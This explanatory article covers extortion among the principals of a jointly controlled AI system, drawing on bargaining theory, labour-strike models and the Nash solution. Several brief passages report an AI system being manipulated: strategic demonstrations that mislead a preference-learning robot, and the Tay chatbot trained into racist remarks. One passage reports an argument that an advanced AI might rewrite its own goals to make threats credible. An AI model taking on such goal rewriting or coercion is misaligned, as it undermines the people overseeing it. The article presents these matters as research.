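# Extortion among the principals of a jointly controlled AI system

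## Joint AI agents, weights and what counts as extortion

A joint AI agent is a single AI system that acts for two or more principals, which may be people, companies or states with different goals. Because these goals conflict at least sometimes, the system needs a rule for compromise. A simple rule gives each principal a weight, a number that sets how much its interests count in the system's decisions. A principal with a larger weight gets more of what it wants. Extortion among the principals begins when one of them uses its power to do damage, such as by wrecking the system or cutting its funding, to make the others accept a larger weight for itself. Economists have studied threats in bargaining since the 1950s. Joint AI agents are a much newer idea, and most of the theory about them concerns how to build one that the principals would want.

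### Why rivals might build one agent

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to cooperate in deploying an extremely powerful AI system. If they cannot agree on what a shared system should do, each may build its own under time pressure, with less time to make sure it is safe. A shared system would avoid this race, but only if each side finds the terms attractive enough to sign. Critch adds that difficult or complicated negotiations are more likely to break down. The same structure appears when a couple buys a domestic robot and gives it conflicting commands. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, add the examples of office software controlled jointly by a team and a web security system shared by several companies or nations.

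Neither paper offers evidence that states would pool their AI systems. The race is the motivation for the mathematics, which holds for any principals who decide to share a system.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Call the principals A and B, and write U_A and U_B for their utilities, the numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one principal without making it worse for the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. As Critch and Russell restate a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, principals with the same beliefs about the consequences of every policy should want an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of weights, it gives the highest expected value of

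w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B

where neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. (When the principals' beliefs differ, the weights have to shift as evidence comes in.)

The proof is geometric. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The agent can also toss a coin at the start and follow whichever policy the coin picks, so the points fill a region without dents. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, which moves outward as the sum increases. The last point the line touches before leaving the region is on the frontier. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, and each point on the frontier can be reached with some slope.

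So once two principals agree that the policy should be Pareto-optimal, they only have to settle A's share of the total weight. The theorem doesn't determine that share. Critch points out that serving one player and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. The principals have to bargain over the share, and anything that affects the bargaining, including a threat, can change it.

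### A worked example: 100 units of compute

Suppose the joint agent has 100 units of computing power to divide between A and B, and each principal's utility is the square root of the units it receives. The square root represents diminishing returns. The first 25 units give a principal a utility of 5, and the next 25 add only about 2 more.

Because the units add up to 100 and each principal's units equal its utility squared, the frontier is the curve U_A² + U_B² = 100, a quarter of a circle. One more unit for A adds w_A/(2U_A) to the weighted sum, and one more unit for B adds w_B/(2U_B). The agent moves compute from one to the other until these amounts are equal, which happens where U_A/U_B = w_A/w_B. The units are therefore split in the ratio of the squared weights. When the weights are nearly equal, raising a principal's weight by one percentage point gives it about two more units.

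| Weight on A | Weight on B | Units to A | Units to B | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 6.33 | 7.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 5.55 | 8.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 3.94 | 9.19 |

Working alone, each principal would reach a utility of 4, so the disagreement point, which is what they get if bargaining breaks down, is (4, 4). With equal weights, each gains 3.07 over this. With a weight of 0.30, A gets only 3.94 and would do better working alone, so the bargaining range for either principal's weight runs from just above 0.30 to just under 0.70. More generally, Critch states that a Pareto-optimal policy can still leave a player below its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and that a rational player will refuse such a policy.

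A principal's outside option is what it gets by leaving the arrangement for good. Before the agent is built, this is the same as the disagreement point, and both are 4. The two can differ once the agent exists. If A and B renegotiate the weights a year later and the talks fail, the old agent may keep running with equal weights, and each still gets 7.07. A principal who leaves gets 4, or less if it has scrapped its own machines.

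The example works only if the frontier is curved. If each principal's utility were the number of units it received, each unit would add w_A to the weighted sum if it went to A and w_B if it went to B, regardless of how the other units were divided. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent would give A all 100 units, and with equal weights it would have no reason to prefer one division over another, so no pair of weights would single out a 60–40 split.

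Frontiers with corners cause a different problem. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two people who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Any weight between one third and two thirds produces an even split, and just outside that range one person gets everything. A principal who extorts a little more weight could therefore gain nothing, or could cross a threshold and get the whole cake. Critch suggests adjusting the principals' utility functions very slightly to make the frontier curved, which makes them slightly less accurate. On a curve like the quarter circle, each pair of weights produces one division, and any extra weight benefits the principal who gets it.

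### Threats, offers and warnings

Suppose the agent gives its principals equal weights, and B asks for a weight of 0.60. B can back up this request in several ways, only some of which are extortion.

B might hold the passwords to the data centre and threaten to destroy half of the compute unless A agrees to the new weights. If B carries out the threat, 50 units remain and each principal gets 25, for a utility of 5. B would lose as much as A. But A would have a utility of 5.55 under the new weights, so if A believes the threat, giving in is the better choice in this one exchange. B could have demanded a weight of up to about 0.63, at which point A would be indifferent.

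Alternatively, B might have 20 spare units that are useless outside the joint system, and propose to add them in return for a weight of 0.54. A would then receive 50.5 of the 120 units, slightly more than it has now, and B would receive 69.5. This is an offer, because A's position doesn't change if it refuses.

Or a rival consortium might have promised B a utility of 7.5. B tells A this and says it will leave unless the joint agent matches the offer, which requires a weight of about 0.53. Hearing this makes A worse off, since it must either give up some compute or lose a partner. But if the rival's promise is real, B would rather leave than stay on the old terms, and A has learned something it needs to know.

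In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that someone who makes a threat would typically prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. B does not want to destroy compute that it uses itself. It threatens to do so only to influence A, so it has to make the threat believable. In a warning, the speaker tells the hearer what will happen anyway, or what the speaker has its own reasons to do. B's report of the rival's promise is a warning, as is a notice that the data centre will flood unless somebody repairs the roof.

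Schelling's criterion separates threats from warnings, but telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, because in both cases the speaker says it will do something the hearer likes less if the hearer refuses. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed using the normal or expected course of events as that baseline. The speaker has made a threat if the announced consequence of refusing leaves the hearer worse off than the baseline, and an offer if the consequence of complying leaves the hearer better off.

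The word "expected" is ambiguous because it can refer to what usually happens or to what the speaker morally ought to do. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever of these two courses of events the hearer prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat, as most people would want.

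Here, a threat is a declaration that one will make another party worse off than a stated baseline unless it complies. Internal extortion is a principal's use of a threat against the joint agent or the other principals to gain weight. The baseline must be stated because people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about what the baseline is.

### The funder who stops paying

A principal can demand more weight without destroying anything. For example, B has paid the joint agent's electricity bill for two years and now says it will stop paying unless B's weight rises to 0.60. Without the money, the agent shuts down and both principals are back at 4.

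Whether B is making a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. Compared with the past two years, B is threatening A, who would fall from 7.07 to 4. If the baseline is a world in which the two had never met, A would have had 4 anyway, so B is offering to continue a favour on new terms. But if A gave up its own machines because it relied on the joint agent, and can now reach only 2 by itself, B's withdrawal leaves A worse off than if they had never met, and the case looks like a threat again. If a contract obliges B to pay until December, B's proposal would seem to be a threat in November but an offer in January.

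Nozick's suggestion would settle the matter in A's favour, because A prefers the world in which the payments continue. But it would also imply that anyone who has been generous for long enough makes a threat by setting conditions on further generosity. That seems too strong for a funder who never promised anything.

Schelling's question, whether B would want to stop paying the electricity bill, depends on the size of the bill. Suppose paying it takes 1 point off B's utility. B then has 6.07 with the agent and 4 without it, so if B threatens to stop, it is bluffing or has committed itself in advance. If prices rise and the bill takes off 4 points, B has 3.07 with the agent on equal weights and will stop, because it would have 4 alone. Giving B a weight of 0.60 would then leave both better off than they would be apart, since B would get 8.32 minus 4, or 4.32, and A would get 5.55. The same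 demand for more weight is therefore extortion when electricity is cheap and a sensible renegotiation when it is expensive.

A may be unable to tell whether B's demand is extortion, because it sees the demand and perhaps the bill, but not how much the bill hurts B. A founding agreement that lists each principal's payments and when they end would give both a baseline they can check, though it would not show A whether B truly wants to stop paying once free to do so.

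### Lying about preferences

A principal can also gain compute without threatening anyone, by misleading the agent about its own preferences. Suppose the agent gives both principals equal weight but relies on them to report their own utilities, and B claims to get twice as much benefit from any amount of compute as it really does. The agent then maximises U_A + 2U_B. It sends 80 units to B and 20 to A, the same split as if B had reported honestly and held two thirds of the weight. A's utility is 4.47, which is still more than it could reach alone, so A has no reason to leave and may never discover the lie.

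Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem for a robot that learns what several people want by watching them work and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. They apply a theorem of the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies, loosely, that any procedure for collective choice is open to manipulation unless it lets one person dictate the outcome or allows only two outcomes. They also show that finding a profitable lie is practical against a widely used family of learning methods. Their algorithm computes the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, and it ran very quickly in a small simulated world. A strategic demonstrator exaggerates how much it likes or dislikes something. They compare this with Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which pranksters trained in less than a day to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it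 extreme inputs.

Their remedy is to make the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. For example, a person who picks fruit to show the robot which fruit they like also has to live with the fruit they picked. If the reward for each step is a whole number no greater than M, and people care more than M times as much about the direct results of their own work as about what the robot does later, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do. Caring less than that about the direct results still helps. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation fell from one third to one ninth once voters cared as much about the direct results as about what came later. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, recommend the simpler precaution of assessing the principals' interests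 before the system goes into use and not letting it keep learning them from the principals' behaviour.

These measures do little against extortion, because a threat need not contain a lie. B can report its utility function honestly and then truthfully announce that it will destroy half of the compute. Accurate information may even help B, because B can use A's true utilities to work out how much it can demand before A would prefer to accept the damage. Extortion and misreporting overlap when a principal lies about its outside option. Critch notes that a player has some incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, so that the other will concede a higher priority. If B invents the rival's promise of 7.5, it is misreporting, and it is bluffing when it says it will leave.

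### A parliament with blackmail, and a missing model

The possibility of extortion inside a shared decision-maker came up early, in a discussion of ethics. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked how a person should act when they do not know which moral theory is correct, and described a model he had developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A small delegation can still get its way on the issues it cares about most by giving up influence on other issues.

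Delegates who can trade votes can also make threats. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom says that he and Ord want to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but that they have no full specification of what this rules out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion paraphrases Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, as warning that delegates could threaten to vote against something important, making the others desperate to buy their votes. The same participant thought the danger would disappear if the voting rule made everyone secure against a lone obstructer. Another blamed the delegates' intelligence and proposed giving each a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals to accept. Nobody in the exchange worked out either idea. A ban on blackmail also faces the baseline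 problem, since someone has to decide which refusals to cooperate count as blackmail.

The law has long dealt with agents who serve several principals. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality that binds trustees and company directors when the people they serve have conflicting interests. The duty forbids a balance that reflects the director's own interest or favouritism. It does not require equal treatment, and directors may change the weights they give different groups of shareholders as circumstances change. Shareholders therefore have a reason to pressure directors, and the duty does not restrain them from doing so because it binds only the agent.

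The question of extortion cannot arise in the formal model of a joint agent. Critch and Russell have the principals choose a policy before the agent exists, and from then on only the agent acts. The model represents each principal as a set of beliefs and a utility function. They call for future work on detailed models of principals who keep some active control over the system after its creation, and note that in real life "principals usually continue to exist in their agents' environments". For example, a principal who still pays the electricity bill, holds a password or employs the engineers can still act.

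## Sabotage, withholding and defection as sources of leverage

When B asks for more weight, A compares the new terms with what will happen if it refuses. B can change that comparison by threatening to damage the joint agent, withhold something the agent needs, or leave. All three threats can support the same demand, but they affect different quantities, which changes how much B can ask for and how far A should believe B.

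### What each threat changes

Sabotage lowers the payoff of the other principals. In the example of 100 units of compute and equal weights, destroying half of the units hurts A and B equally, because the agent divides the rest according to the same weights. A shared agent therefore spreads most damage over all its principals, including the one who caused it.

Damage that hits only A works differently. Suppose B spoils the system for A alone, so that A gets half as much utility as before from any amount of compute. An agent that maximises the sum of the two utilities then moves compute to where it does more good, giving 20 units to A and 80 to B. A's utility drops to 2.24 and B's rises to 8.94, so the agent rewards the sabotage even though its weights stay fixed. B would want to do this even if it had nothing to demand, so by Schelling's criterion its announcement would be a warning rather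 than a threat.

Withholding reduces what the agent produces. If B supplies 40 of the 100 units and switches them off, 60 remain and each principal gets 30, for a utility of 5.48. B's leverage depends on how badly the agent needs the input and how soon A can replace it. A sole supplier of electricity can stop all production, while a principal who withholds a dataset that A can buy next week only delays A by a week. B can also restore the input at any time, so it can withhold for a day, watch the reaction and try again.

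B's leverage from defection comes from its own outside option, and A's loss when B leaves is a side effect. The rival consortium's promise of 7.5 gives B a real reason to leave. If the offer were worth only 6, B would prefer to stay under equal weights, and its talk of leaving might not change the bargain at all. Any staff or copied data B takes with it raise the value of its new arrangement and may lower the value of what A has left.

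The table compares the threats, assuming that B's 40 units are useless elsewhere and that the joint agent cannot run without B. If B leaves, A therefore goes back to 4.

| B's threat | A's utility if B carries it out | B's utility if B carries it out | Highest weight A would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy half of the compute | 5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Switch off its own 40 units | 5.48 | 5.48 | 0.60 |
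| Leave for the rival | 4 | 7.5 | 0.70 |

The last column shows the most A would give up, assuming A is certain that B would carry out its threat and A has no chance to bargain.

### Hold-up

B's highest possible weight rises when A has made itself dependent on the joint agent. If A scraps its own machines and can reach only 2 alone, it would rather accept 4 units of compute than see B leave, and B's maximum goes from 0.70 to 0.83. Economists call this hold-up, where one partner can demand better terms once the other has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere.

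In 1978 the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated this kind of leverage with a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's running costs and the cost of the machine. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. The owner would not have bought the press to rent it out for less than $5,500, but after the purchase the publisher can push the price down by almost $2,000 a day and still be the owner's best customer. Oliver Williamson, who built much of his theory of the firm on such investments, called this change a "fundamental transformation", in which partners who could choose among many others before signing become tied to one another.

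Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied how expecting this affects the earlier decision to invest. No contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it when the contract doesn't say. Ownership therefore affects what each side can get if talks fail, and so how much each is willing to invest. Suppose an investment costs A 3 and adds 4 to the value of the partnership, but has no value outside it. If A expects to split the 4 evenly in a later renegotiation, it would get back only 2, so it doesn't invest, even though the partners together would have gained 1. Extortion can thus do harm even if nobody makes a threat. Long-term contracts can reduce the problem, but they have drawbacks of their own.

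These economists had presses and factories in mind, and how well their theory fits AI inputs is a matter of judgement. A principal risks little by lending a shared system standard chips that stay on its own premises, because it can use them for other work, but it risks much more by paying for a data centre on a partner's land.

A principal who contributes data can keep a copy, so it loses little value by sharing. It does lose leverage, because it cannot easily take back what the agent has already learned and can withhold only fresh data. Engineers who spend years on one shared system acquire skills that are worth less elsewhere, which leaves both them and the principal who paid for their training open to pressure. They can also resign, so a principal's threat to withdraw its staff depends on their agreement. In general, a principal who contributes month by month can threaten to stop, whereas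 one who contributes everything at the start gives the others something to use against it.

### Empty threats and believable ones

A's ceiling matters only if A believes B's threat. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob were sure that she would press it, he would pay. But if he refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. If she cares only about money and expects no further dealings, she won't press it, and Bob can work this out beforehand. Her threat is therefore not credible, even though the damage to Bob would be twenty times the cost to her.

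Paying is still cheaper for Bob if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that Alice will press the button. If Alice can bind herself to press it after a refusal, she comes out ahead on average if Bob pays more than a third of the time. Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to retaliate, an attack costs Alice $2,500, and she needs him to pay more than about 70% of the time to come out ahead.

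B's threats can also be ranked by how carrying them out would change B's own utility. Destroying half of the compute would lower it by 2.07. Switching off B's own 40 units would lower it by 1.59, less whatever B saves on power. Leaving for the rival would raise it by 0.43. A should therefore believe a well-documented plan to defect, but needs a further reason to believe a threat to wreck a system that B also depends on.

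Reputation can give unions and firms a reason to fight. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, describe a model by Calabuig and Olcina in which a few unions and firms are "tough" and fight unless they get nearly everything. Ordinary ones imitate them, because an opponent who thinks they are tough will concede in every later round. This causes a run of strikes early in the relationship, even if tough types are very rare, and the run is longer when both sides care more about the future. Chun and colleagues find it unsatisfying that the fighting stops once reputations are settled. They prefer the economist John Hicks's observation that "weapons grow rusty if unused", which implies that a union has to strike now and then to keep its threat credible.

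Principals who expect to renegotiate for years have the same motive. But a principal who wrecks one shared system also shows future partners what it is like to work with. Baumann expects this second effect to outweigh the first in most cases, but acknowledges that this depends heavily on the setting. Reputation also affects the target, because paying invites further demands, and a $1,000 concession can end up costing far more than $1,000.

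B can commit itself in advance instead of building a reputation. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI system might do this by rewriting its own goals. If its new goals heavily penalize breaking its word, carrying out a threat that would otherwise waste resources becomes its best option. This works only if others can see at least part of the new goals. It also makes reputation less useful, because a system that has broken a promise can rewrite itself again and ask to be trusted again. A principal who negotiates through its own AI system might one day have this option, though the paper offers an argument and a fictional story rather than an experiment.

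Commitment is also dangerous for the party that uses it. If B commits to attacking after a refusal and A has already committed to refusing, the attack happens. Baumann leaves open whether better ways to commit favour the threatener or the target, even for agents that can read each other's source code.

Finally, B can carry out a threat in small steps. Suppose Alice's button destroys $500 at a time and costs her $25 a press. One press shows Bob that she is willing to spend money to hurt him, and leaves him $9,500 to protect. But dividing the threat doesn't make it credible if Bob knows that she cares only about money and that the button works only twenty times. The last press would gain her nothing, so she wouldn't make it. Bob therefore has no reason to pay before it, which makes the nineteenth press pointless too, and so on back to the first. Small steps help when Bob is unsure about her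 motives, or when there is no last step. Withholding often has no last step, because B can stop payments this month and face the same choice again next month.

### Reopening an agreement that is still running

Labour economists have studied this kind of repeated pressure in detail. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, and Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modelled a union and a firm that already have a wage contract and are renegotiating it. The set-ups are essentially the same, and Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2014), in *On equilibrium payoffs in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time*, restate the timing:

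1. The firm and its workers can produce a surplus of 1 in each period. Under the old contract the workers get w₀ and the firm gets 1 − w₀.
2. The union proposes a new wage. If the firm accepts, that wage holds for ever.
3. If the firm refuses, the union either strikes, and both sides get nothing for that period, or keeps working at the old wage.
4. In the next period the firm makes the proposal. If the union refuses it, the union again chooses between striking and working.
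5. The two sides keep taking turns until one of them accepts.

A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only a fraction δ of its value today, so a patient side has a δ close to 1. Haller and Holden gave both sides the same δ, while Fernandez and Glazer allowed them to differ. Each side knows the other's payoffs. The models use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each side's plan to be its best choice at every point, including points that the plans would never reach. This rules out threats that the union would not want to carry out.

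The lowest equilibrium wage is the old wage, w₀. If the firm will never pay more than that, a strike only costs the workers a period's pay. The union therefore never strikes, and the firm has no reason to raise its offer.

The highest wage comes from a selective pattern of threats. The union plans to strike whenever the firm rejects its proposal, but to keep working at the old wage when it rejects the firm's. When both sides have the same δ, the union gets

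w₀ + (1 − w₀)/(1 + δ)

and the firm agrees to this in the first period, without a strike. With an old wage of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9, the new wage is 0.76. If the firm refused, it would get nothing for one period and about 0.26 in each period after that. Allowing for the delay, this is worth 0.24 a period, exactly what it gets by accepting.

The union would carry out its threat to strike. If it strikes, it loses 0.5 now but secures a wage of about 0.74 from the next period on, for a discounted average of 0.66 a period. If it backs down, both sides switch to the equilibrium in which it never strikes, and the wage stays at 0.5. The threat is credible as long as the old wage, w₀, is no greater than δ². With a δ of 0.6 the limit is 0.36, so a union that already earns 0.5 cannot credibly threaten to strike, and the old wage is the only equilibrium.

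Striking more often would not help. Fernandez and Glazer showed that a union bound to strike after every disagreement gets 1/(1 + δ) if both sides are equally patient, which is only 0.53 in the example. Such a union also loses its pay when it rejects the firm's proposals, so the firm can offer less. However, Holden later proved that a union committed to strike for only two periods at a time faces a single equilibrium instead of a range, according to *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2012).

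Bolt corrected the result for the highest wage in 1995, showing that the selective pattern is an equilibrium only if the union is no more patient than the firm. If the union is more patient, the firm does better by rejecting every proposal and making only unacceptable ones, since its workers still work in every second period. A modified pattern of strikes restores an equilibrium, and Houba and Wen later worked out the exact range for all degrees of patience.

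### Why strikes happen when everyone is fully informed

In both of these equilibria the parties settle at once. But because many wages are possible, the wage the parties expect can depend on what each has just done, so strikes can actually occur.

With the same numbers, suppose both sides expect a two-period strike followed by a wage of 0.65. If the union returns to work early or asks for less, both will expect the old wage permanently. If the firm tries to settle early, both will expect the highest wage the union could get. At the start, going through with the strike is worth 0.53 a period to the union, against 0.5 for giving up. When the firm's turn to propose comes, waiting is worth 0.315 to it, against 0.263 for trying to settle. So the strike lasts both periods and destroys 19% of the value of the relationship, although both sides would have been better off signing at 0.6 on the first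 day. Each side is afraid to concede first because of what the other would conclude from it, even though neither is mistaken about the facts.

Faster talks don't remove the problem, because more rounds of strike then fit into the same period. As the time between proposals shrinks, the possible loss in this example approaches a quarter of the total value. Fernandez and Glazer concluded that the longest possible strike gets longer as the old wage falls and the firm becomes more profitable. A union that already earns most of the surplus has too much to lose by striking. Rusinowska and Ozkardas (2015) also found that, when patience changes over time, a strike before agreement requires a low enough old wage.

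*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) replaces the strike with any game that two parties might play while they disagree. It shows that some such games give neither side any leverage. In one example, a player can accept a loss of 0.2 during the disagreement to give the other 0.6. The player who benefits can offer compensation in its next proposal, and this supports a better final share for it. In another example, the loss is 1.1 and the benefit 0.9. Compensation would exceed the benefit, so the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on the usual terms. Similarly, a striking union gives up pay and has to recover it through the new wage.

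Chun and colleagues doubt that these models explain actual strikes, because the plans for what happens after each deviation are hard to justify in practice and having so many equilibria makes prediction nearly impossible. Most economists have instead explained strikes by private information. A firm knows its profits better than the union does, and a profitable firm loses more from a stoppage, so the union can infer from a firm's willingness to sit through one that its profits are probably lower. Private information may play the same role in a joint agent whose principals cannot see how much a payment hurts the one who makes it.

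Chun and colleagues also offer another explanation that works with full information. In their model, the firm and the union spend resources every period on preparing for a fight, and a union that loses a strike disappears. Peaceful bargaining lasts only if

2C ≥ (e_u + e_f) × δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δ)

where C is each side's cost of a strike, e_u and e_f are the two sides' regular costs of preparation, and λ is the union's chance of winning. With even odds and a δ of 0.9, a strike breaks out if it costs the two sides together less than 4.5 times what they spend on preparation per period. More patience makes a strike more likely, because the winner saves those costs for longer. If principals spend heavily on protecting a shared system from one another, a showdown that removes one of them for good could look attractive for the same reason.

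### From wages to weights

In a joint agent, the principals bargain over weights instead of a wage, and withholding an input takes the place of a strike. The agent keeps running on the old weights while A and B talk, and B decides in each period whether to supply electricity. Suppose that B loses nothing by supplying it, that each principal gets 4 from its own machines whenever the power is off, and that δ is 0.9. The lowest equilibrium weight for B is its present 0.50. If B plans to cut the power only after A rejects its proposals, it can obtain a weight of just under 0.60. A's utility then falls from 7.07 to 5.59, and B's rises to 8.29. The power never goes off, so a later observer would see only that the two principals agreed to new weights.

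The comparison depends on the agent continuing to run on its old terms. Cramton and Tracy, in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, note that in many countries the terms of an expired labour contract continue to apply until the union strikes. A joint agent's old terms continue to apply only if its founders provide for this. The strike models also start when a contract is up for renegotiation. A principal who cuts the power before its contract expires may be breaking it. That should deter the principal if a court can make it pay, but states that share a system may have no such court.

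The models don't cover permanent damage, since production resumes in full when a strike ends. Defection is closer to the situation in *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, where a worker bargains while holding another firm's offer and still earning the old wage. The basic strike model also assumes that only the workers can stop work. Fernandez and Glazer discuss an extension in which the firm can lock them out, and A may likewise have something to withhold from B.

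The threat can also weaken while the parties negotiate. According to *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, when the threat changes over time and both sides know the facts, the settlement is an average of the wages that each threat would produce, weighted by how long each would last. Suppose a year of the agreement remains and A needs two months to find another electricity supplier. If B's threat gives B a weight of 0.60 for those two months and 0.50 afterwards, B's weight in the settlement is about 0.52 by the same rule.

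Evidence from American labour disputes suggests that strikes give workers less leverage when employers can replace them. *Strikes and Holdouts* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) models unions as choosing between striking and continuing to work under the old contract. Striking becomes more attractive as inflation erodes the old wage or other jobs become easier to find. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* (1994) tested such predictions on major contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989. The data supported them, but much more weakly after 1981. One interpretation is that employers had become more willing to replace strikers permanently, which weakened the threat to strike. The data cannot show this directly, because if the threat of replacement deters strikes, there are few strikes to observe.

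A joint agent may have more than two principals. If B demands weight from ten others at once, each would prefer that the rest supply it. Baumann points out that a victim who gives in can still suffer if the others refuse and the threatener carries out the threat, which makes giving in less attractive. But a threatener can also target victims one at a time if they don't act together. Baumann is unsure which effect is stronger.

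The most important difference is probably that the new wage in the basic model lasts for ever. If B gains a weight of 0.60 by threatening to cut the power, it still controls the power afterwards and can make another demand. If A foresees this, the first concession is worth less to A than the model assumes.

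## How bargaining rules convert a threat into weight

Even if A believes B's threat to destroy half of the compute, they still have to agree on a weight for B between 0.50 and 0.63. Economists model this choice with a bargaining rule, a formula that picks one of the outcomes the principals could reach together, based on what each would get if the talks failed (the disagreement point). A threat changes the disagreement point. If failure would now be worse for one side than for the other, the rule picks an outcome with different weights.

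### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences in full. He looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

1. The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
2. If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
3. Measuring a utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the outcome.
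4. If some outcomes that the rule did not pick become unavailable, and the disagreement point stays where it is, the rule still picks the same outcome.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the outcome that makes the product

(U_A − d_A)(U_B − d_B)

as large as possible, where d_A and d_B are what A and B get at the disagreement point. Each bracket is one principal's gain from the deal, and neither may be negative.

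To see why, we can choose the units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every feasible pair of utilities then lies on or below the line U_A + U_B = 2. If one lay above it, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the largest feasible product. If the whole area under the line were feasible, the two sides would be in identical positions, and the first two conditions would pick (1, 1). Some of that area isn't feasible, but by the fourth condition, removing that part doesn't change the choice.

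On a curved frontier, the chosen outcome also fixes the weights. At the maximum, a small step along the frontier leaves the product unchanged, so what A gains and B loses in that step must be in proportion to their gains from the deal. The joint agent picks the same outcome when

w_A / w_B = (U_B − d_B) / (U_A − d_A)

The principal who gains less from the deal therefore gets the larger weight. The third condition also blocks one of the lies that worked against an agent with fixed equal weights. If B claims to get twice as much benefit from every unit of compute, the rule halves B's weight relative to A's, so the division stays the same.

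### A threat that A never carries out

With a disagreement point of (4, 4), the product is largest when each principal has 7.07. Both gain 3.07, so the weights are equal.

Now suppose A finds a way to jam B's own machines. Jamming them would cost A something too, so a breakdown would leave A with 3 and B with 1. The 100 units are still there and the frontier hasn't moved. On the quarter circle, the product is largest where

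U_A(U_A − 3) = U_B(U_B − 1)

which happens at about (7.63, 6.46). A gains 4.63 from the deal and B gains 5.46, so A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54. A gets 58 units of compute instead of 50, and the jammer stays switched off.

The same calculation shows how much B gains from making threats. If A believes each threat and the Nash rule decides the outcome, B usually gets much less than the most A would concede.

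| B's threat | Disagreement point (A, B) | Highest weight A would concede | B's weight under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy half of the compute | (5, 5) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Switch off its own 40 units | (5.48, 5.48) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Leave for the rival | (4, 7.5) | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The first two threats gain B nothing, because they would hurt both principals equally and leave neither needing a deal more than the other. They would help a principal who started in a weaker bargaining position. If B had a weight of only 0.40 in an agent that keeps running during the talks, a credible threat to cut the power and return both principals to 4 would raise B's weight to 0.50.

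The effect of the third threat depends on how the rule treats an outside offer. Ray and Vohra (2024) study groups that could walk out of a larger agreement together. They derive a rule from axioms in which what such a group could get elsewhere limits the outcome but is not subtracted from anyone's payoff. If A and B treated the rival's promise this way and kept (4, 4) as the disagreement point, B would get exactly 7.5, for a weight of 0.53. Subtracting the promise, as in the table, gives B a weight of 0.61, because B then gets the 7.5 plus a share of whatever the deal adds. The founders of a joint agent could agree in advance which treatment to use.

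### When each side chooses its threat

So far the disagreement point has been a given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the two sides choose it. As Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, restate the game, it has two stages:

1. Each side independently commits itself to a threat. The two threats together determine what both would get without a deal.
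2. The sides receive the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point.

Each side chooses its threat for its effect on the second stage, so it may choose an action that it would never take for its own sake. Suppose A can jam B's machines, which lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3, and B can jam A's, which lowers B's payoff by 1 and A's by 2. If neither jams the other, each gets 4 on its own. The table gives A's weight for each pair of threats.

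| | B threatens nothing | B threatens to jam |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens nothing | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A threatens to jam | 0.54 | 0.52 |

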